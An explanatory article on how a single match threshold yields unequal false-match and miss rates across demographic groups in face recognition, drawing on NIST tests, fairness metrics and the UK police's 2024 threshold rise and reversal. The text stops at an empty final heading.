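# Per-group thresholds in face recognition and content moderation

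## How one match threshold gives different groups different error rates

Face recognition software compares two photographs of faces and produces a score for how similar the faces are. Whoever runs the system sets a match threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores at or above it as showing the same person.

Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, and with many algorithms this produces far more false matches in some groups than in others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. One proposed remedy is a per-group threshold, which depends on the demographic group a person is assigned to. Whether that is a good idea depends partly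 on what causes the difference in error rates.

### From a photograph to a score

A detector first finds the face in the image. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a long list of numbers that encodes identity. The developer has trained the network on photographs labelled by person, so that two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. The network is not built to recognize particular individuals, and in use it mostly processes faces of people who were not in its training data.

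A second component compares two templates and produces the similarity score. One common method treats each template's list of numbers as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows.

Each developer chooses its own scale for the score. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72 and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118, both strong matches. An older algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.562, a failed match. A score can therefore be interpreted only with the threshold for that algorithm, and often for that version of it. A score of 0.56 does not mean a 56% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

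The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions two typical aims, meeting a security target and limiting how many candidates go to human reviewers. The same threshold then applies to everyone, because the system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

### Verification and search

In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, a person claims an identity and the system compares their face with a single stored template. In one-to-many search, or identification, the system compares a new image, the probe, with a gallery of stored faces, and no one has to claim an identity.

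Some searches return only the faces, if any, that score at or above the threshold. Others, which police have traditionally used for investigations, return a fixed number of the closest faces, say 50, however low their scores, and a human reviewer looks through them. With a fixed list, a search for someone who is absent from the gallery always returns wrong candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues conclude that what matters in such searches is how well the reviewer rejects wrong faces, not group differences in the algorithm's false positives. Even with equal rates, though, the reviewer may see closer lookalikes for a group whose members score high against one another.

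Some practice falls between the two. In Grother's example of how a search with Clearview AI's software might go, a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the operator may lower it to 42, which returns two leads for a human to compare. A per-group threshold makes a difference only where a threshold helps determine the result.

### The four error rates

A system can match two different people, which is a false positive, or fail to match a person with themselves, which is a false negative. Verification and search each have a rate for both errors:

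- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold.
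- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold. One minus this is the hit rate, or true positive identification rate (TPIR).

To measure FMR, a tester runs many comparisons between different people and divides the number of scores at or above the threshold by the number of comparisons. The rate depends heavily on which people are paired. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave false positive rates about 100 times as high as pairing them at random. Here, a group's FMR means the rate when both people belong to that group.

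### A toy example

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, comparisons of different people have a mean score of 0, and comparisons of the same person have a mean of 7. A threshold of 4 is then four standard deviations above the different-person mean and three below the same-person mean. The false match rate (FMR) is 0.003%, or about one in 32,000, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.13%, or about one in 740.

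Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts FNMR to 0.003% but raises FMR to 0.13%. Raising it to 5 cuts FMR to about one in 3.5 million but raises FNMR to 2.3%. Moving the threshold always lowers one rate and raises the other, because a higher threshold rejects more correct matches along with more false ones. Only an algorithm that separates the two sets of scores more widely can lower both rates.

Now add a group B, for whom both means are 0.5 higher.

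| Group | Mean score, different people | Mean score, same person | FMR at threshold 4 | FNMR at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.023% | 0.02% |

The algorithm separates people equally well in both groups, since the two means are 7 apart in each. But B has seven times as many false matches as A, and about a sixth as many false non-matches. The gap in false matches is this large because the threshold is far out in the tail of the bell curve, where scores quickly become rarer. At a threshold of 3, the same shift would multiply false matches by less than five. Real systems also operate in the tail. Grother and colleagues put typical FMR targets between one in a hundred and one in a million.

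Real scores can behave much like this. Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, ran four algorithms on 53,231 US mugshots of 13,119 people. With all four, both the different-person scores and the same-person scores of African Americans were shifted upward relative to those of white people. At a fixed threshold, African Americans therefore had more false matches and generally fewer false non-matches. For one of the algorithms the researchers also measured how far apart the two means were, in units of the scores' spread. The answer was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people, so the algorithm told people apart about equally well in both groups, as in the toy example. (The real distributions were not perfectly normal, so these figures are approximate.)

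Researchers often compare accuracy across groups by fixing the false match rate (FMR) at the same value for each and reporting the false non-match rate. When Krishnapriya and colleagues did that, two algorithms looked better on white people and two looked better on African Americans, although the scores had shifted in the same direction in all four. Each group reaches the chosen FMR at a different threshold, so the comparison reflects per-group thresholds, which most working systems lack.

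In the toy example, group B has more of one kind of error and fewer of the other. Poor photographs can break that pattern by lowering same-person scores. NIST notes that cameras can underexpose skin that reflects less light, which may increase missed matches for people with darker skin. A group can then have more errors of both kinds, and moving its threshold will reduce one kind only by increasing the other.

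### How a gallery multiplies false matches

A false match rate of one in 32,000 sounds harmless, and for a phone it may be. In a search, though, every face in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If an algorithm compares the probe with each of N people separately, it avoids a false positive only when all N comparisons fall below the threshold. Each does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, then

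FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and when N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is very nearly

FPIR = N × FMR.

Ten times as many people in the gallery means about ten times as many false alarms per search.

NIST gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and a threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 500 × 0.000001, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit each day, the casino should expect five false alarms a day. Its staff would have to distinguish these from any real cheats, perhaps by taking more photographs or looking at a visitor's car and companions.

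The same arithmetic carries a gap between groups into search. Take the toy example with a gallery of 1,000 people, all from the same group as the person searched. FPIR is 3.1% for group A and 20.8% for group B. (The shortcut N × FMR would give 23% for B, which shows it starting to fail as the product grows.)

Most galleries are mixed, so the FPIR also depends on how many people from each group they contain. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula by multiplying the size of each group in the gallery by the rate at which its members falsely match the person searched, and adding the results. NIST's slides illustrate this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. The FPIR is then about 20% for a woman who isn't in the gallery and 0.8% for a man who isn't, so women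 get 25 times as many false alarms per search even though they are a minority of the gallery. If the police search for one group twice as often as another, that group will also collect twice as many false positives at the same FPIR.

These formulas do not fit every product. Most one-to-many algorithms compare the probe with each face in turn, but a significant minority work differently, for example by adjusting the scores based on the whole gallery. With some of these, FPIR hardly rises as the gallery grows, and differences between groups also shrink. An operator can find out how such an algorithm behaves only by testing it on actual searches.

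### Who bears the errors

If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to try again, but a false match lets someone else into the phone. Apple puts the chance of a random person unlocking a phone with Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. The phone is also less secure for owners in a group with a high FMR.

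At an aircraft gate, the gallery might hold a few hundred passengers, and nearly everyone who approaches the camera is in it. A false negative sends a passenger to the desk to board with paper documents, and can leave a visa-holder's departure unrecorded. A false positive could let a stowaway board or a traveller at the wrong gate fly to the wrong place. NIST judges that a gap between groups in false positives at the gate would mainly harm the airline and the immigration database. Few people at a gate are impostors, so the gap would rarely have an effect.

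A police watchlist reverses this. Tens of thousands of people may pass a camera in a day, and almost none are on the list. A false negative lets a wanted person walk by, which is bad for the police and the public. A false positive can lead officers to stop or even detain a bystander, and since so few passers-by are on the list, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even at a low FPIR. The extra false positives fall on innocent members of the group with the higher rate. I would therefore worry much more about group B's sevenfold FMR on a watchlist than at a boarding gate, even if the algorithm and threshold were identical.

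### What an operator can do

An operator that finds such a gap has four broad options. It can raise the shared threshold until even the group with the most false matches has an acceptable rate, as NIST recommends. It can set a separate threshold for each group so that all have the same FMR. It can normalise the scores, rescaling them before applying the threshold so that one threshold has a similar effect on everyone. Or it can switch to an algorithm with smaller gaps, or decline to use face recognition for that purpose.

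Classifiers that moderate online posts or filter chatbot requests also give each item a score, and the operator acts on items at or above a threshold. If harmless posts in one dialect tend to score a little higher than those in another, a single threshold will wrongly flag a larger share of the first dialect's harmless posts.

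## What NIST's tests of commercial face recognition show

Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them all on the same large collections of government photographs. The algorithms are prototypes, so a customer may buy a somewhat different version. Since the 2019 report, NIST has renamed the programme from the Face Recognition Vendor Test to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

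### The 2019 report

Grother and colleagues used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people for the 2019 report, NISTIR 8280. The images came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications, and cameras at US border crossings. The first three sets mostly met the standards for such photographs, but the border pictures did not because there was little time to take them and little control over the surroundings.

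In the immigration application photographs, false positive rates were highest among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among those born in Eastern Europe. Rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100. Some algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. In the mugshots, which are labeled by race, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets, though this gap was smaller than the one by race. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

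False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm and the camera. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates, while white and African American people had the lowest. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates, especially if they were older. Unlike the border pictures, the mugshots were taken with a standard photographic set-up designed to work well across races.

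Grother and colleagues reported both error rates for every group at a fixed threshold, and criticised most academic studies for fixing the false match rate instead. They also complained that people often cite two studies as evidence about face recognition when those studies tested gender classifiers, which did badly on black women. A gender classifier sorts a single face into a category, whereas face recognition compares two faces and uses different algorithms.

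McLaughlin and Castro (2020) read the report more favourably in *The Critics Were Wrong*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. They argued that the best algorithms were highly accurate and had "vanishingly small differences" between groups. Grother and colleagues did find some very accurate one-to-many algorithms with no detectable false positive differential. But a difference can be tiny in absolute terms and still matter. If the false match rate (FMR) rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the increase is only a tenth of a percentage point, but in a search of 1,000 people from the affected group it raises the chance of a false positive from 1% to 63%.

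Developers have worked on the problem since then. In July 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that NIST's latest tests showed less bias, though it was hard to measure how much less. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, described the demographic differences in the September 2026 one-to-one results as persistent.

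### The current one-to-one test

NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page covers five regions, five age groups and two sexes, for a total of 50 groups. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, and then measures each group's FMR at that threshold.

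This is more realistic than pairing people at random, because someone travelling on a stolen passport would presumably choose one whose owner was of the same sex and about the same age.

In NIST's slides of December 2025, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics had an FMR of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Another chart in the same slides puts the Polish men's rate at one in 24,000, which would make the gap larger.

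Region of birth explains only part of this spread, because the two extreme groups also differ in sex and age. Among men aged 20 to 35, the same algorithm's rates ran from one in 24,000 in Poland to about one in 1,550 in the country with the highest rate, a 15-fold difference. An operator who checked only young men would therefore miss much of the spread.

Even the Polish men had a higher FMR than the overall figure of one in 33,000, probably because the overall figure is not an average of the groups in the chart. For a similar chart in the 2019 report, NIST took the threshold from a separate experiment with pairs of mugshots. Any quoted FMR depends on the pairs the tester used, so it may not match the rate an operator gets.

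NIST tests false negatives on different photographs, comparing medium-quality pictures from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits. It also uses a stricter threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. The two summary tables are useful for comparing algorithms, but they do not give both error rates at a single threshold, which an operator would need to know before choosing a threshold.

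### The current one-to-many test

For searches, NIST built a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults. The searches use 858,098 better photographs from application offices, which show 654,431 people, some of them in the gallery and some not. NIST divides everyone into eight groups by sex and region of birth. The gallery contains very different numbers from each group:

| Region of birth | Women in gallery | Men in gallery |
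|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |

NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.2% for East European women. It then applies that threshold to the other seven groups.

With one algorithm, the FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. At this threshold, about 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned someone else. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women, so it was at most about 0.6% for every group. Both algorithms were tested on the same photographs and the same uneven gallery, so neither the faces nor the test made a 200-fold gap unavoidable.

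NIST also recorded who was mistaken for whom. With one algorithm, about one in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the database returned another East Asian woman. The equivalent rate for East European men was about one in 1,300. False matches across groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group. Most false matches that reach a human reviewer will therefore show someone of the same sex and a similar ethnic background, and these are presumably the hardest to reject.

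To allow for the uneven gallery, NIST estimates the underlying FMR by dividing each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery. There were more than three times as many East Asian as East European women in the gallery, so the 200-fold gap in FPIR becomes roughly a 60-fold gap in estimated FMR. NIST also highlights a 19-fold gap in FPIR between West African and East European women. There were fewer than half as many West African women in the gallery, so that gap grows to 50- or 60-fold. The two gaps look very different in the table of search results, but the algorithms were about equally prone to confuse two women from the affected region. (The estimate works only for algorithms that compare the probe with each face separately.)

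The eight groups leave out age, which can have a large effect on the FPIR. In a talk on NIST's work, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, Grother (2022) showed results for a Canon algorithm with a gallery of 1.6 million. At a threshold that gave an FPIR of one in 1,000 for men aged 30 to 45, the FPIR for the worst-affected combination of age and sex was about 3%, or 30 times as high. Women had a higher FPIR than men in every age band.

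### Why false positives differ more than false negatives

The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives usually happen because bad lighting, a turned head, years of ageing or something similar lowers the similarity score between two pictures of the same person. These problems can affect some groups more than others, for example when skin is underexposed, or when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people, who then appear at an angle. Careful photography prevents much of this, so with good pictures there are few false negatives in any group, and a large gap between groups is unlikely.

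A false positive happens when the algorithm gives two different people's faces a high similarity score, and a better photograph does not necessarily lower that score. NIST attributes the gaps between groups to similarity scores that are shifted for one group relative to another, which can happen when the developer's training data contains too few people from that group. Some algorithms developed in China have low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which fits this explanation. NIST adds that developers have not trained the algorithms to give every group the same false positive rate.

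As in the toy example, a threshold far out in the tail then magnifies the effect of the shift on false matches. At an FMR of 0.00003, a group whose mean score is 1.3 standard deviations higher will have about 100 times as many false matches. The algorithm may still give nearly all pairs of different people in that group a low score, so a measure of its average performance would barely reflect the difference.

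### The objection that the images are too clean

Canmetin and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, objected that NIST's images are "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". A portrait from a visa office is easier to match than a frame from a street camera.

NIST accepts that its photographs do not include every kind of defect, but replies that large gaps in false positives appear even with good photographs. Poor quality might widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm, and researchers have not yet established when each happens.

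The reply is a convincing defence of the finding that gaps exist, but it is less useful to an operator trying to predict error rates on its own cameras. A low-resolution or blurred probe can greatly increase false positives in a search, so an algorithm with an acceptable FPIR on visa photographs might have an unacceptable one on surveillance video. Grother and colleagues recommended that owners test the algorithm on their own images. British police have commissioned such tests on live cameras.

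### Reducing the gaps to one number

With 50 groups and hundreds of algorithms, a buyer needs some way to summarise the gaps. In 2022, NIST published NISTIR 8429, a report on how to do this. Grother presented its measures as targets for developers to work towards and as material for an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10.

Researchers had already proposed other measures, including *Fairness Discrepancy Rate*, from the Swiss institute Idiap. According to *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (2024), it takes the largest difference between any two groups in FMR, does the same for the false non-match rate (FNMR), and combines the two. But the two rates are on very different scales. Suppose FMR is one in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another, while FNMR is 1% and 3%. The difference is about 0.001 in FMR and 0.02 in FNMR. With equal weights, the threefold gap in FNMR would count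 20 times as much as the hundredfold gap in FMR.

NIST's early proposal used ratios, which avoid this problem. But Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, pointed out that a ratio has no upper limit and is undefined if one group's error rate is zero. They preferred the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

The published standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires two measures, according to NIST. A tester calculates each of them separately for false positives and false negatives:

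- **Worst group over geometric mean.** The tester divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) A value of 1 means that all groups have the same rate.
- **Gini coefficient.** The tester takes the average difference between every pair of groups and divides it by twice the mean rate. The result is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if a single group has all the errors.

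NIST applies both measures to error rates at one threshold shared by all groups. Vemury and Howard likewise used a single threshold per algorithm when they compared the candidates. If the tester instead gave each group its own threshold to equalise FMR, the ratio for false matches would be 1 and the Gini coefficient would be 0 by construction, whatever the algorithm did on a shared threshold. (The 2022 draft of the standard also had a term, "differential treatment", for acting on people according to their demographic characteristics. A per-group threshold would seem to qualify.)

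The two measures can rank systems differently. Here are two imaginary systems, with false matches per million comparisons in four groups of equal size:

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

Lower is better on both measures. Y scores better on the first because X's one very low rate lowers its geometric mean. X scores better on the Gini coefficient because three of its four groups have the same rate. The worst rate is 100 per million in both systems, so someone who cares only about the worst-off group has no reason to prefer either.

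Both measures can also get worse when an algorithm improves. If Y's developer cuts group 1's rate from 20 to 1 and changes nothing else, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 4.7 and the Gini coefficient from 0.44 to 0.57. Conversely, as Vemury and Howard noted, an algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match is perfectly fair by this standard, because its FMR is 100% for everyone.

They therefore suggested considering fairness and accuracy together. Using results for 127 algorithms from the 2019 report, they removed every algorithm that another one matched or beat on both counts, which left nine. One of these, from Intellifusion, had an FNMR of 0.38% and a Gini-based score of 0.37. Another, from Didglobal, had a lower FNMR of 0.22% but distributed its errors less equally, with a score of 0.54. The method shortens the list, but the buyer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a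 more equal distribution of errors.

The testing company Fime compared 19 fairness measures in *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* and found that they can lead to different conclusions about the same system. According to Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026), the research shows that no single measure is reliable for assessing demographic bias. Buyers would do better to ask for each group's FMR and FNMR at the threshold they plan to use. NIST's one-to-one table at least gives the best and worst groups' rates alongside the summary measures, so readers can see whether a small gap comes from uniformly good or uniformly bad results.

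### Who the groups represent

Only the mugshots in NIST's tests are labeled by race or ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth for the other photographs. To make this a reasonable substitute, it selects countries with little recent migration from other continents, leaving out places such as the United States, Britain and France. It then combines countries into regions to get larger samples.

These regions are broad. Nigeria alone includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples, and NIST has no data that would separate them. A result for people born in West Africa also may not apply to African Americans or black Britons, many of whom have ancestors from several parts of the world. The one-to-many table has no obvious row for someone with one Nigerian and one Polish parent. An operator in London or Chicago can use NIST's results to find algorithms with small gaps between groups, but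 not to determine the error rates for its own population.

NIST deliberately chose regions that are far apart, and it gives this as the reason false matches across regions are so rare in its results. The boundaries between groups would presumably be less sharp in a city with many people of mixed or neighbouring ancestry.

Because FPIR depends on the gallery, NIST warns that its search figures do not apply to other galleries. Comparing the algorithms is more useful, since they all searched the same gallery.

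Operators often use the threshold that the supplier recommends, which the supplier may have chosen in internal trials on a different population. If a group with a higher FPIR is common among the people the operator enrols and searches, false positives will be more frequent than in the supplier's trials. NIST advises operators to test the system before and after they install it, and to set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR.

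## One shared threshold, set for the group with the most false matches

NIST advises operators to keep a single threshold but to set it for the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). To do this, someone runs many searches for people who are not in the gallery and measures each group's FPIR at a range of thresholds. The operator then finds, for each group, the lowest threshold that meets the target FPIR, and uses the highest of these thresholds for everyone.

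### The case for the rule

The operator can apply this rule without knowing which group a person belongs to. A camera outside a station has no record of the race, age or birthplace of the people who walk past, and a detective with a still from a shop's CCTV may not know these details either. NIST notes that even with this information, a system usually could not adjust its threshold to each person. The operator needs group labels only for the test images, and the people in those images can supply their own.

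The rule also treats everyone alike by requiring the same minimum score for a match. It gives some protection to people who don't fit neatly into the tester's categories. For example, someone with one Nigerian and one Polish parent is protected as long as people like them are not falsely matched more often than the group with the highest false match rate in the test.

Operators already raise the threshold when a gallery grows, to offset the extra false alarms. A group with ten times the false match rate (FMR) has much the same effect on a search as a gallery ten times the size. The number of correct matches lost at the higher threshold depends on the algorithm and the photographs.

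### The toy example at a threshold of 4.5

Suppose the target in the toy example is group A's FMR at a threshold of 4, about one in 32,000. Group B reaches that rate at a threshold of 4.5, so 4.5 becomes the threshold for both groups.

| Group | FMR at 4 | FMR at 4.5 | FNMR at 4 | FNMR at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| B | 0.023% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.13% |

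B now has the error rates that A had before. A's false match rate falls to about one in 290,000, far below the target, and its miss rate rises from 0.13% to 0.62%. In a search of 1,000 people from the same group, FPIR drops from 20.8% to 3.1% for B and from 3.1% to 0.3% for A.

Nobody is more likely to be falsely matched than before, but both groups have more misses, and most of the extra misses are in group A. If A makes up 95% of the users of a passport gate, 100,000 genuine attempts will produce about 600 misses instead of 130. The extra 470 people have to try again or see an officer, which seems a minor inconvenience. In a police search, the same change could leave offenders unidentified.

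The relative gap also widens, from seven times as many false matches in B as in A to nine times as many, because the threshold is further out in the tail. The standard measure that divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean would rise from 2.7 to 3.1, even though false matches have fallen by more than 85% in both groups.

### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

British police have used face recognition on the Police National Database since 2014. They take an image from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media and compare it with more than 19 million custody photographs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports about 25,000 searches a month. Typically, more than one officer reviews the faces a search returns.

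The search algorithm comes from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The 401 test subjects came from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the gallery and 3,914 for people who did not.

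Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked faces almost perfectly for every group. It put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more, and it could not process the remaining image.

With a threshold, differences between the groups appeared:

| Threshold | Hit rate, Asian | Hit rate, Black | Hit rate, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | FPIR, Black women |
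|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, hit rates were similar, but false positives were more than 100 times as common for Black subjects as for White subjects. That ratio is imprecise because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

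At a threshold of 0.9, no group had any false matches, but there were many more misses. The algorithm missed 2% of Asian subjects, 9% of White subjects and 13% of Black subjects. These differences were also statistically significant, so the inequality had moved from false matches to misses.

A threshold of 0.85 avoided most of both problems. Overall, it cut FPIR from 2.7% to 0.2% and lowered the hit rate only from 99.0% to 97.4%. An operator who wanted every group's FPIR to be about 1% or less would choose a threshold near this one. NIST's rule would therefore have worked well on these photographs, because the large gap in misses appeared only when the threshold was stricter than this target required.

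### Who gains and who loses as the threshold rises

Asian subjects fit the pattern in the toy example, with more false positives than White subjects and fewer misses. Black women had by far the most false positives at 0.8, but they don't fit the pattern, because their hit rate at 0.9 was 90.1%, slightly below the 92.1% for White women. An upward shift in all their scores can't fully explain these results.

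Black men had an FPIR of 0.4% at 0.8, so they had little to gain from a higher threshold. But their hit rate fell from 98.9% at 0.8 to 95.3% at 0.85 and 83.0% at 0.9, the lowest of any group. Raising the threshold to protect Black women therefore mostly reduces correct matches of other people, especially Black men.

Whether that is unfair to Black men depends on who suffers from a miss. NIST points out that when a search fails to match a crime-scene photograph, the person in it benefits because they may escape further investigation. If that person is guilty, the miss harms society, and it may also harm an innocent suspect whom a correct match would have cleared. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect. An unequal hit rate is still a problem, particularly for victims, but it is a smaller injustice than an equally large gap in false matches.

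The National Physical Laboratory stresses that a false match puts someone in the gallery at risk, not the person in the probe image, because the person in the gallery may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The laboratory therefore also counted the wrongly returned people by group. Most, but not all, came from the same group as the person in the probe image.

Equal numbers of searches were run for each group, all for people who were not in the database. Without a threshold, the top candidate was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a White man in 13%. At a threshold of 0.7, only 34% of searches returned anyone, but 37% of the top candidates they returned were Black women and 4% were White men. The chance that a search would wrongly put a Black woman first therefore fell from 20% to about 13%, while the chance for a White man fell from 13% to about 1%. The threshold helped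 both groups, but it helped White men much more and made the wrong candidates less balanced across groups.

The laboratory also concluded that the mix of people the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. It reweighted its results to match arrest figures, in which about 1% of the people were Black women and 69% were White men. At the same threshold of 0.7, Black women then made up 9% of the wrong top candidates and White men made up 29%.

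### Which group is the worst?

The shared threshold depends on how finely the tester divides people. At a threshold of 0.8, FPIR was 3.8% for women, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76, so young Black women may well have had a higher rate than Black women as a whole. An operator who looked only at race would choose a lower threshold than one who looked at both race and sex.

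Finer groups, however, contain fewer people, so their rates are less certain. The test included only 60 Black women, who would account for about 590 of the searches for absent people. Under a common rule of thumb, an error that does not occur in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n. Zero false positives in 590 searches is therefore compatible with an FPIR of up to about 0.5%. The uncertainty is actually greater, because repeated searches for the same woman are not independent. The test found no statistically significant differences in FPIR at 0.85, but with so few false positives it could easily have missed real ones.

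NIST suggests running an operational system in an offline bulk-search mode to produce enough searches. This would also deal with the difference between a test gallery and the real one. The Police National Database is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's gallery and presumably contains a much larger share of White men.

As a rough calculation, suppose the database's photographs follow the arrest figures and the algorithm compares the probe with each face separately. The database would then hold about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery, and about 84 times as many of White women. At a threshold of 0.8, FPIR would rise from 9.9% to nearly 50% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for White women, so the gap would shrink from about a hundredfold to sixfold. Police might therefore need a stricter threshold than 0.85, and would lose more correct matches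 than in the test. The increase in FPIR could be smaller if the algorithm adjusts scores for the size of the gallery.

### The threshold rise of 2024

The police tried a stricter threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes what happened, based on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an earlier review by the National Physical Laboratory that the system suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

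Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged that the change had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

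A fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches that return a possible match would leave investigators who run 25,000 searches a month with about 10,500 fewer searches that produce a lead. Some of those leads may have been wrong, and the figures do not include how many were correct. A high percentage is not in itself a sign of success, because with no threshold at all, every search would return a possible match.

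In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 kept about 92% of correct matches. If police searches kept the same share, at most about 15 in every 100 would have returned a correct match before the change, since only 14 still returned anyone after it. At least 41 of the original 56 would then have returned only wrong people, and the higher threshold would have removed very few correct matches.

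But the laboratory's photographs were generally sharp and well framed. A strict threshold could lose far more correct matches with CCTV images. If only 40% of correct matches survived the change, there could have been as many as 35 correct matches before it, and 21 of the 42 lost leads could have been correct. The raised threshold is not public, which makes it even harder to choose between these accounts.

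The police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads to find out how many were valuable. They could also have tried a threshold between the old and new ones. Restoring the old threshold within weeks makes sense only if most of the lost leads were valuable, or if officers could reliably discard the wrong ones. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

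Few outsiders could challenge the decision at the time. Home Office ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about it only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

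### Can officers make up for a lower threshold?

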